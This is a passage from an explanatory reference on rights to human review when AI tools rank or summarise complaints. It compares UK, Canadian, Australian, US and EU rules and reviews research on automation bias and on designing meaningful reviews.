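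As under the EU guidelines, a token sign-off does not count as human involvement. Under the draft, the person involved should also understand the system and review every decision before it takes effect. If staff read ten of the 200 low-ranked letters that arrive in a week, the other 190 rankings are still solely automated.

The draft contrasts this with a human resources manager who reviews clocking-in data after software flags an employee for lateness, then decides whether to give a warning. A caseworker who reads the tenant's letter before confirming her ranking is also making the decision, but one who only approves a list of scores is not. Token review may be common. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that many organisations that claimed to have human review in recruitment did it inconsistently or superficially.

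### The four safeguards

If the rules apply, Article 22C requires the body to provide information and to let the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains what each safeguard involves. ICO guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice.

The body must explain the particular decision to the person it affects, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should cover the factors behind the decision, whether the system used profiling and whether another organisation's data contributed. The body should provide it with the decision and tell the person how to challenge the outcome. In the draft's loan example, an applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found.

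For the tenant, an adequate explanation could be short: "Our software ranked your complaint as routine. It used a summary that mentions damp in two bedrooms, three visits by your landlord and your request for repairs and compensation. Routine complaints currently wait about 20 weeks." The draft also recommends an audit trail of the key points in the decision. Without one, the body might struggle to write even a short explanation like this.

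The person affected must have a chance to make representations, which means giving their view and any information the organisation missed. The draft doesn't prescribe a method, such as a form or phone line, but it asks the organisation to consider, among other things, people's needs and how far they can reverse or limit the decision's effects in the time available.

**Human intervention** requires a person to review the decision and be able to change it. The draft distinguishes this from human involvement, which happens before the decision and may mean that the rules don't apply to it. Reviewers should be suitably qualified, have access to the original facts and consider any new evidence. In this case, that means reading the letter and listening to what she adds. The organisation should record how they carried out the review. It should also monitor the results, because frequent changes to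 decisions may point to a fault in the software.

Spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard either, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. Under the Act's separate rules for law enforcement, a police force can withhold the usual safeguards if they would, for instance, obstruct an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody asks. A complaint body could likewise reconsider its low-ranked cases automatically, in addition to offering reviews on request. This would protect people who don't know that software ranked their complaints.

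**Contesting the decision.** The body must have a way to challenge or appeal the decision, and must tell people about it. The draft adds little except that the process need not be complicated. It doesn't require an independent person to decide the challenge, or even someone new. It also notes that people may use all three rights to respond at the same time, so it is unclear what contesting adds to human intervention. A plausible difference is that someone deciding a challenge should answer the person's argument, while a reviewer could reconsider the decision without doing so.

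The body must act on a request without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. These limits suit a refused loan better than a place in a queue. If the tenant asks for a review on the first day of her 20-week wait, a reply after a month would still help her a good deal, but a reply after three months would come in week 13 and could save her at most seven weeks.

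If the body ignores her request, she can complain to the ICO, but the ICO's own triage of complaints has drawn criticism. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics were threatening legal action and accusing the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints. They compared its new approach to sorting and investigating complaints to a "digital bin".

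### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's federal rules apply even if an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions and any system they developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020. A system is within scope if it gives an officer a score, recommendation or summary while they are deciding a case.

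The guide's examples resemble complaint triage. The directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined, and a summary that helps officers determine eligibility. It does not cover sorting by rules in legislation that require no judgement, or sending an email to a particular inbox because it contains certain keywords. If a federal department handled the tenant's complaint, the directive would therefore probably cover the summary and the urgency score, but not simple keyword routing.

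A department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use. The result places the system at one of four levels, which depend partly on how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. The level then determines the safeguards listed in an appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the 2023 version, the rules on human involvement were as follows:

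| Level | Typical effect | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person, with set points for human intervention along the way |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person, with set points for human intervention along the way |

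At all four levels, the department has the same basic duty to tell people about any options they have to challenge the decision. The directive doesn't create a new appeal, so people can use only an internal complaint or a court case if the law offers nothing else.

A triage tool's impact level would depend heavily on how the department describes the harm. A lost place in the queue suggests a low level because staff can restore it, but a child spending the winter in a damp bedroom suggests a higher one because that harm can't be undone. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed further amendments, and the government revised the directive in 2025, so departments should take the exact duties from the current text.

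### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's debate is largely about Robodebt, a scheme that ran from the mid-2010s until 2019. It calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. Many people did not owe these debts but were left to prove the figures wrong. More than 400,000 people received unlawful demands. In 2023 a Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

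The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. The consultation had not led to a statute by the end of 2025, so anyone designing a review route should check whether a bill has been introduced since.

In the meantime, Australian federal agencies follow the Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, whose second version took effect in December 2025. It requires agencies to name accountable officials, publish transparency statements and assess the risks of certain uses. These duties do not give individuals a right to human review. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations covered by the Act to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs and personal information. This includes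 decisions a person makes with a program's help, if what the program does is substantially and directly related to the decision.

Ordinary administrative law may not guarantee court review of an automated refusal. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The tax office was therefore not bound by its mistaken letter. The same reasoning could hurt complainants, because the less an official thinks about a refusal, the harder it may be to show that there is a decision for a court to review.

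### US federal agencies and high-impact AI

The US Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, explicitly instructs federal agencies to offer human review. The instruction is in Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. That memorandum replaced one that was only a year old, so an agency should check that it is still current.

The instruction applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can still count as high-impact if a human oversees it. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing, impact assessments and trained staff. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal against negative effects, "when appropriate". Agencies can use an existing appeal process.

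Those two words give agencies a good deal of freedom, and an agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in some circumstances. The memorandum directs agencies but gives a complainant no obvious way to enforce it in court.

### Comparing the four countries

The table compares the rules on three points that matter to someone in the tenant's position.

| Country | Does it apply if a person signs off the AI's suggestion? | Does it cover delay as well as refusal? | Does it bind complaint bodies? |
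|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only if the sign-off is a token one | Probably, if the delay has a significant effect | Yes, public and private |
| Canada | Yes, but any appeal depends on other law | Triage tools are covered; a way to challenge the delay itself is uncertain | Only those within listed federal institutions |
| Australia | No general right to review; the duty of openness can apply | No specific right | Federal bodies have duties under the AI policy |
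| United States | Yes, if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision | Possibly, if the delay has a significant effect | Federal agencies only |

The British and American rules on sign-off are similar. Both apply if a caseworker approves an AI recommendation without looking at the file. If the caseworker reads everything and then agrees with the software, the British right no longer applies. The American one may still apply, but the agency can argue that the caseworker's own reading was the principal basis for the decision. Canada avoids this argument because its test is only whether the system contributed to the decision. The EU's new directive will use the same test for consumer disputes from 2028.

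Delay is hard to deal with under any of these rules because there must be a decision to review. Canada's directive can apply to a tool that ranks complaints by urgency from the day it goes into use, but a tenant may have no decision to challenge while she waits for her complaint to be handled. The UK draft handles this best, since its hospital example treats the triage itself as the decision.

The UK rules cover the widest range of bodies. They apply to public ombudsmen, private dispute schemes and the ICO itself, even when an outside supplier provides the tool. The Canadian directive excludes some federal institutions, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, and does not cover provincial ombudsmen or private dispute schemes. The American memorandum would cover the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which takes complaints about housing discrimination, but not state ombudsmen. Australia's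 federal AI policy does not cover industry ombudsmen. A tenant who complains to a body outside these federal rules has to rely on state or provincial law, or on whatever review the body chooses to offer.

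## Telling people and letting them ask

Most rights to a review depend on the tenant asking for one. Nothing prompts her to ask, because she gets no refusal letter and the wait looks like an ordinary backlog.

A Leiden University guide to profiling by Dutch municipalities has separate advice for people with a decision letter, people with an appointment and people with neither, such as the tenant. Even people who know that a computer decided something about them may not know what they can do. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents described in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), nearly two in five were unaware of their right to human intervention.

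Failing to tell people can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over software that deactivated drivers' accounts. The reasons included insufficient information on profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber is appealing. It denies that permanent deactivations were fully automated, as Monterie (2026) reports in *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op*. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Unlike those drivers, who could see that the app had locked them out, the tenant can't see her place in the queue.

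### When to tell people, and what to say

A body can tell people about its software when they complain, after the software has ranked the complaint, or both. A notice on the complaint form reaches people before the software ranks their complaint, and EU consumer dispute bodies that use automated means will have to give advance notice from 2028. But someone filling in the form can't yet know whether anything will go wrong, and is probably thinking about the problem they are reporting.

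A notice after triage can tell the tenant what happened to her own complaint, but the body has to write to everyone in the routine queue, and some of them will object. Software can rank a letter within seconds, so the body can include the result in the acknowledgement it already sends, which may avoid extra postage. For low rankings, this notice matters more than the one on the form.

The summary should give the case's ranking, the likely wait, the information the software used, the circumstances that make a case urgent, and a way to ask a person to look again. The body handling the case should also ask early on where it can safely send letters, because a summary that mentions domestic abuse could be dangerous if it arrives at a shared address.

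### Making it easy to ask

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. A form that demands full reasons can end up requiring the stronger evidence just to start a review. The tenant can't say what is wrong with her ranking before she has seen what it was based on. Reasons save time by directing the reviewer to the right page, but an optional question would get most of that benefit. If 40 of the 200 people ranked low in a week asked for a review, spending five minutes reading each of their letters would take under three and a half hours. The body can reasonably ask what is new when someone repeats a request.

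The tenant should be able to ask for a human review, as should a relative or advice worker who has her permission, which she could give over the phone. Paid representatives might challenge every routine ranking because it takes them little effort. The body could ask them to say what each summary leaves out.

A landlord that is a company has no rights under Article 22, because the GDPR protects only people, although the new EU directive will let a trader request a review of an outcome. A landlord should be able to report that it finished the repairs yesterday. It probably shouldn't be able to hold up an urgent case by disputing the ranking, since opening a case too early harms the landlord much less than a delay could harm the child.

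**Time limits.** People should be able to challenge a ranking at any time while the case is still waiting, because the facts can change. For example, the tenant's son might go back to hospital in week nine. A deadline makes more sense for a refusal, if it leaves time to get advice. The refusal letter should also mention any separate deadline for going to court.

The body should set itself a deadline of a few days for answering. The GDPR allows up to three months for each request, so if the tenant asked first what the software used and then for a review, her 20-week wait could be over before she heard back about the review.

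**Phone and paper.** A request for review shouldn't go through the tool it challenges. If the tenant posts a two-page letter and mentions her son on the second page, the same software might summarise it as "tenant asks for an update". A phone line avoids this and helps people who find writing difficult. The person who answers can read the summary aloud and ask whether anyone at home is ill. Staff should log the call as a request for review even if she never uses the word "review".

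A case should keep its place in the queue during a review, and the body should promise this in the notice, because someone who fears losing 12 weeks of waiting may decide not to ask for a review. A reviewer might notice that the complaint is out of scope, but the body would have found that out anyway. If a review reverses a refusal, the complaint should take the place it would have reached by then had it not been refused.

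### What EU law requires in an explanation

The leading EU case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The credit agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. In 2019 she won a court order for a proper explanation, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already told her enough.

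When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to the person's data. The explanation is mainly meant to let people give their view and contest the decision, so they must be able to understand which of their data the software used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and an explanation is required even when the system is complex. The Court added that it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

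An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. National law can't automatically deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. A complaint body therefore can't refuse to explain a ranking just because its contract with the supplier is confidential.

The Court pointed out that checking whether data are correct falls under the ordinary right of access to personal data, which applies whether or not software made the decision alone. This may help the tenant more than the rest of the judgment, because the AI summary of her letter is very likely her personal data. If she knew the summary existed, she could ask for a copy even if the body insisted that a person had approved her ranking.

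In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the types of data used and how much each factor counts overall. A person can then request a specific explanation of the decision about them, including the data used, the weight of each factor and intermediate steps such as scores. An AI summary seems to be an intermediate step too.

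Explaining decisions on request works for someone who has just been refused a loan, but it works badly for triage, where nothing prompts people to ask. Under the UK regulator's draft, an explanation should come with the decision, which suits the tenant better.

Under the Dutch draft, asking a language model to explain its own decision doesn't count as an explanation, PPC Land reports. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 can add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. The authority thinks it is not yet possible to adequately explain the decisions of large neural networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). An organisation that lets such a network make significant decisions alone would therefore probably break the law.

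A complaint body could reduce the problem by using a language model only to write the summary and using a short list of published rules to score urgency. The tenant could then compare the summary with her letter and apply the rules herself. Having a person decide the ranking would be safer still. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making* reports that the authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, so complaint bodies should check whether these points have changed.

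### Why an explanation may not reveal a mistake

A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed a result, for example, "Your complaint would have been urgent if you had reported having no heating." Such explanations are easy to produce and understand. They are useful to someone who accepts the result and wants a different one next time. But the tenant's heating works, so this statement could be true and still not help her.

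Huang and Grote use the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts and income is wrong. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned her debt-to-income ratio. Many other counterfactuals would be equally true, and the bank might prefer to give her one that raises no awkward questions. Huang and Grote conclude that it would be easier and better to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct.

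Counterfactuals work better for exposing discrimination. The Dutch draft describes a man in Finland who learned, after a lender's software rejected him, that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The explanation showed that the result depended on things that shouldn't matter, so he didn't need to find an error in his data. A complainant would have a similar objection if their complaint would have ranked higher with the same facts written in more fluent English.

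In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove more generally that finding an error somewhere in a model isn't enough to overturn a particular ranking, because most models make errors somewhere. Suppose two almost identical damp complaints should get the same ranking but don't. One ranking must be wrong, but it could be the other family's. Or suppose an explanation shows that each extra contractor visit lowers the urgency score, which seems backwards. This may show only that the tool's estimate is off for some complaint similar to hers.

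The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation by its own standards: wrong information about the person that would change the result if corrected, a relevant fact the system never took into account, and disagreement among models that are equally good overall.

The missing asthma could fall under either of the first two. If the tool has a field for health risks and the field is set to "none", the information is wrong, and correcting it should raise the score. If the tool doesn't use health information, correcting the summary won't change the score, and a person has to judge how much the asthma matters.

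Disagreement between models is less useful here. Suppose the body could have chosen any of ten equally good models, and three of them would have flagged the tenant's case. Either those three are right or the other seven are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, which would be a good reason for a person to look. But this assumes that the models have correct information. If they all read the same inaccurate summary, all ten could agree that her case is routine.

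| What the tenant learns | What it tells her about the ranking |
|---|---|
| Her score was 0.03 and the threshold was 0.10 | Why her case is routine, but not whether it should be |
| Having no heating would have made her case urgent | How a different complaint would rank |
| Three of ten equally good models would have flagged the case | The ranking is doubtful |
| The summary doesn't mention her son's asthma | The software was missing an important fact |
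| With the asthma added, the score is 0.30 | The omission changed the result |

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers with at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with one of 11 for those with none. Stewart thinks this mostly reflects which cases get evidence and reach court. The coding probably contributes too, because a case could count as having partial access if the challengers made specific, testable claims, which is easier for people with strong cases. The figures therefore can't show that sending people their summaries would change more rankings. The reason to send them is that the tenant can't correct a summary she hasn't seen.

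All three papers also suggest letting people test a system with changed information. At a complaint body, the reviewer could do this for the tenant by adding the asthma to the summary and running the tool again. A higher score would confirm that the omission mattered. If the score stayed low, the reviewer should still be free to move the tenant up.

### The risk that people will game the ranking

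If a body tells people that illness makes a case urgent, some will exaggerate an illness. Huang and Grote accept that people who understand a system can manipulate it, and that privileged people are better placed to do so. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly consider situations where both sides want the correct decision. That is only partly true of a queue, since almost everyone would like to be nearer the front.

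Secrecy also treats people unequally. A firm that submits hundreds of complaints will learn what gets a quick response, while the tenant with only one complaint has no way to find out. The general criteria are often already public, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's are.

The details are more sensitive, because if a body published the exact phrases its classifier looks for, anyone could paste them into a letter. The Dutch draft allows an organisation to limit an explanation when it can point to a concrete risk of manipulation, but not to withhold it altogether. The organisation must say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person about the right to complain to the authority and go to court. Under this approach, the body could keep its list of phrases secret and still show the tenant her summary, which reveals almost nothing about how the tool would rank anyone else.

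Some people will still exaggerate, a problem staff also face when they read letters without any software. Suppose notices prompt 30 people to report a health risk in one week, and 20 of them are exaggerating. Moving all 30 up would catch ten missed cases but add 20 false alarms. This is worthwhile even if the body considers a missed case only five times as bad as a false alarm. But if staff can open just 20 urgent cases a week, the false alarms would fill a week's places and delay people in real danger. A reviewer could deter many exaggerated claims by asking about diagnosis and treatment on the phone and requesting an appointment letter later.

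### A poor notice and a good one

Neither of these notices comes from a real complaint body. Both are samples written for this reference, and both are for the tenant.

**Poor notice (sample)**

> Thank you for your complaint. We may use automated tools, including artificial intelligence, to help us manage cases efficiently. These tools could affect how we process your complaint. Our privacy policy has more information about your rights.

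**Good notice (sample)**

> **Your complaint is in our routine queue. Please check that we have understood it.**
>
> Software wrote this summary of your letter: "Damp and mould in two bedrooms since October, landlord has attended three times, tenant wants repairs and compensation."
>
> Our software used only this summary to decide how urgent your complaint is. No member of staff has read your whole letter yet. We expect to open your case in about 20 weeks.
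>
> We open cases sooner if there is a risk to someone's health or safety, or if someone could lose their home. Does the summary leave out anything like this? Has anything changed since you wrote?
>
> You can ask a member of staff to read your letter and decide again. You don't have to give a reason. You can call Dana Reed on the number above, or write "review" on this page and post it back. Someone you trust can ask for you.
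>
> We will answer within five working days, and you will keep your place in the queue while we look. If you disagree with our answer, we will tell you where you can go next.

The poor notice is accurate, and it might meet the EU directive's requirement to tell people about automated means if they see it early enough. But it uses "may" and "could". Hogan Lovells notes that an Amsterdam court found these words too unclear for an explanation. The notice also doesn't tell the tenant that her complaint has a ranking, so she would probably put the notice away and wait.

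The good notice gives her an 18-word summary of her letter that doesn't mention her son. The summary alone might not have made her call, because everything in it is correct and she might assume that any summary leaves things out. A list of urgent circumstances alone might not have been enough either, because she would remember telling the body about the asthma on page four. When she sees both, she can tell that the software left out a fact that matters.

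The sentence about staff also helps her legally, because her rights under Article 22 depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. An organisation that would be embarrassed to send that sentence could have someone read the letters.

The notice won't help someone who can't read it or has stopped opening official post. If the body knows that someone has trouble with letters, staff could phone them instead.

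## Carrying out a review that can change the result

Suppose the tenant opens the notice three weeks late, sees that the summary leaves out her son, and phones to ask for a review. A reviewer opens her case on a screen that shows the summary, the score of 0.03 and the word "routine". The summary describes an ordinary damp complaint, so the reviewer confirms the ranking. A person has reviewed her case, but the review could not have changed the result because it relied on the same summary that left out her son.

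A reviewer with the power to move a complainant's case also needs time to read her letter, and what the reviewer sees first matters a good deal.

### What makes an intervention meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on human intervention in July 2025. The announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), lists four groups of factors: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority had explained each group in a consultation draft that March, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It wrote the draft mainly for staff who step in before a decision takes effect, but considers the same factors relevant to a review afterwards.

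| Factor | What the draft recommends | In the tenant's review |
|---|---|---|
| People | Reviewers weigh everything relevant, including facts the software never had, and could decide without it | The reviewer reads all six pages and can phone her |
| Technology and design | The screen is clear and neutral, and reviewers can correct wrong data | The letter opens before the score, and the reviewer can add the asthma |
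| Process | Reviewers have enough time and can overrule the software in practice as well as on paper | The reviewer has no daily quota to meet and can move the case without a manager's approval |
| Governance | The organisation trains reviewers, tests them and takes responsibility for the outcome | Managers test reviewers with planted errors and don't punish honest mistakes |

In one of the draft's examples, the complaints department of a delivery service uses an algorithm to select complaints for investigation by customer rating, and a person judges whether each complaint is specific and serious enough. The person contributes something because a rating can't show how specific or serious a complaint is.

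Reviewers need a way to override the system, the relevant information, the freedom to use both, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are really trying to protect the people affected. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, takes these four conditions from earlier research. The EDPS also cites experiments in which the European Commission's research centre gave 1,400 professionals AI recommendations about hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A reviewer whose managers want a short urgent queue might also put the organisation's interests first.

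Formal authority can also mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. The staff handbook said that the system recorded every correction, and according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer warned advisers that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. A complaint body creates the same pressure if it demands written reasons only when a reviewer changes a ranking, so it should also ask for reasons when the reviewer leaves the ranking unchanged.

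Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, lists the controls that an Austrian court treated as evidence of real human involvement. They include training advisers to make their own assessment, keeping records, discussing results with the people concerned and offering an independent review. The UK regulator's draft criteria are similar.

### Whether reviewers notice the software's mistakes

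A body could meet all these conditions and still have reviewers who miss errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most people can't do. People tend to accept poor recommendations and reject good ones. The tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it is called automation bias.

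Green is especially doubtful about review on request. It puts the burden of asking on people who have already been harmed and may not know they can ask. When a reviewer overrides the software, the new decision is often worse. A human check can also make a poor tool look safe and leave the reviewer to take the blame. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

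The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew little about and had no stake in. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks similar to their own work. Complaint reviewers are closer to these experts, although 13 studies are not many. But expertise does not fully protect against the bias. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly where the AI's suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were.

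Some people trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US Military Academy cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. When reviewing urgency, too much distrust is probably safer than too much trust, as long as the urgent queue has room. Wrongly doubting a "routine" ranking adds a false alarm, which does less harm than leaving a child in a damp bedroom because the reviewer wrongly trusted the ranking.

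A wrong suggestion can lead caseworkers to make mistakes on questions they would have answered correctly alone. Nava, which built a chatbot to explain the rules of benefit programmes, reports a trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions based on real experiences. Those who saw no suggestions got 49% of the answers right. Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points. But on the easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers by two-thirds, which would take 90% down to 30%. Most caseworkers would recognise a child with asthma in a mouldy room as urgent, so a wrong "routine" label could do the most damage in a case like this.

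The effort required also affects whether reviewers correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation tasks with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Some reviewers won't open the letter if it is three clicks away in a scanned attachment and the summary is already on the screen.

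Most of this research tests whether people follow wrong advice that they can see, but the tenant's problem is an omission. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports a similar worry from respondents to the Dutch consultation, who warned that people concentrate on the information in front of them and ignore what they don't know.

Hiding an AI's uncertain predictions may not always help. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged three patient cases alone and then six with AI input. Some saw every prediction, while others saw all but the uncertain ones. Withholding these reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, or missed cases. Perhaps some clinicians took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

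A reviewer who relies on an AI summary may lose information without saving time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites the one relevant comparison here, a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. When the AI highlighted passages in the original text, the students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better.

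### When officials decide every case but software sorts them first

From 2015, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into red, amber and green. An official decided every application, but the colour affected how the official looked at it. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that officials examined red applications more sceptically, took longer over them and refused far more of them.

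Nationality was one of the factors that determined the colour, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it treated as higher risk. The challengers also described a feedback loop in which a high refusal rate for a nationality could lead to more red ratings, which led to more refusals. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a judge could rule, and said it would redesign the process. It did not accept the allegations, and no court has decided how much the colours changed the results.

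Durham police had a similar arrangement from 2017. Their risk tool rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers made the final choice between prosecution and a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS reports that officers frequently followed the rating.

In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) studied automated risk selection in Dutch public services. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, received 36 complete replies and held group interviews at 11. Nearly all the interviewees took human intervention for granted. Many saw no connection between the software's selection and the way staff then handled the file, because a caseworker still examined each case on its merits.

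Some interviewees were less confident. One pointed out that intervention can amount to initialling a form, with the official still doing what the computer decided. Another admitted that staff got no explanation of what the system had done, and that the process fell just short of the data protection authority's standard. The researchers did not observe any interventions, and several organisations were still working out which selection tools they had. The study therefore shows what these organisations believe about human intervention but gives little evidence of how well it works.

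In August 2025, the regulator urged the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) to plan a check of its selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). According to the Belastingdienst, one of the regulator's three serious concerns was that meaningful intervention did not always follow selection, or that the tax authority had not been able to show that it did.

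Drouen and colleagues found some useful precautions. One organisation uses an algorithm to pick clients for extra help, adds some people at random, and doesn't tell its advisers the scores or who was chosen at random. Another used to make staff follow fixed steps but now deliberately leaves them room to decide. An interviewee explained that random cases help because inspectors who see only offenders begin to think that everyone offends.

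Complaint reviewers could develop the opposite habit. If triage was right in 90 of every 100 cases they review, they will get used to confirming it. Airport screeners have the same problem because dangerous objects are rare, so airport security keeps them alert by adding fictional threats to the X-ray images. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planted errors for people who supervise software, as long as the test harms nobody. A complaint body could use invented letters that mention an illness on page four.

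### A procedure for the reviewer

The following procedure puts the evidence into an order that a small office could manage.

1. A manager gives the case to someone who did not handle it before and who can change the result.
2. The reviewer reads the original letter, the attachments and anything the person has added, before looking at the summary, the score or the first ranking. If something is unclear, the reviewer phones.
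3. The reviewer records a provisional result and the facts that support it.
4. The reviewer opens the AI output and compares the two, looking for anything that either of them missed.
5. The reviewer decides, or asks a second person if the case is too close to call.
6. The reviewer writes to the person with reasons that answer the points they made.
7. The reviewer repairs the effects of any mistake and reports its likely cause.

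The second and third steps are needed because people tend to anchor on what they see first. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output, partly to test whether they think for themselves. The reviewer can't be completely blind to the ranking, since anyone who asks for a review probably has a low one. But a reviewer who has written "child with asthma, urgent" will find it harder to overlook the asthma after seeing a score of 0.03.

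An office with two caseworkers can have them review each other's cases. An office with only one could exchange reviews with another scheme, if data protection rules allow it. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check each high-stakes decision, with a written rule for disagreements. Checking every queue position this way would take a lot of staff time, but it is reasonable for a refusal that ends someone's case. When two reviewers disagree about urgency, the simplest rule is to treat the case as urgent.

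Reviewers also need to know how sure they must be that a case is urgent before they move it. In the earlier example, the software flagged cases with a score above 0.10, and the tenant's full letter would have scored 0.30. If the reviewer moves only cases that are more likely than not to be urgent, a 30% chance isn't enough, and the tenant's case stays where it is. The reviewer would then be holding the tenant to a threshold five times as high as the one the software applied to everyone else. The reviewer should use the same threshold as the software, because the harm of missing an urgent case hasn't changed.

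### A fresh look or a check for error

A body can ask its reviewers to decide the case again from the beginning, or only to check whether the first result contained an error. A check is faster and respects the work staff have already done. It also produces more consistent results, because two careful people can read the same file differently. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, trained research assistants applied detailed guidelines to court files, and their agreement ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the legal requirement. Deciding cases again will therefore change a few results simply because a different person made the decision.

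An error check can miss problems because it depends on what counts as an error. It can find the tenant's problem only if the reviewer compares the summary with the letter, which involves most of the reading that a fresh look requires.

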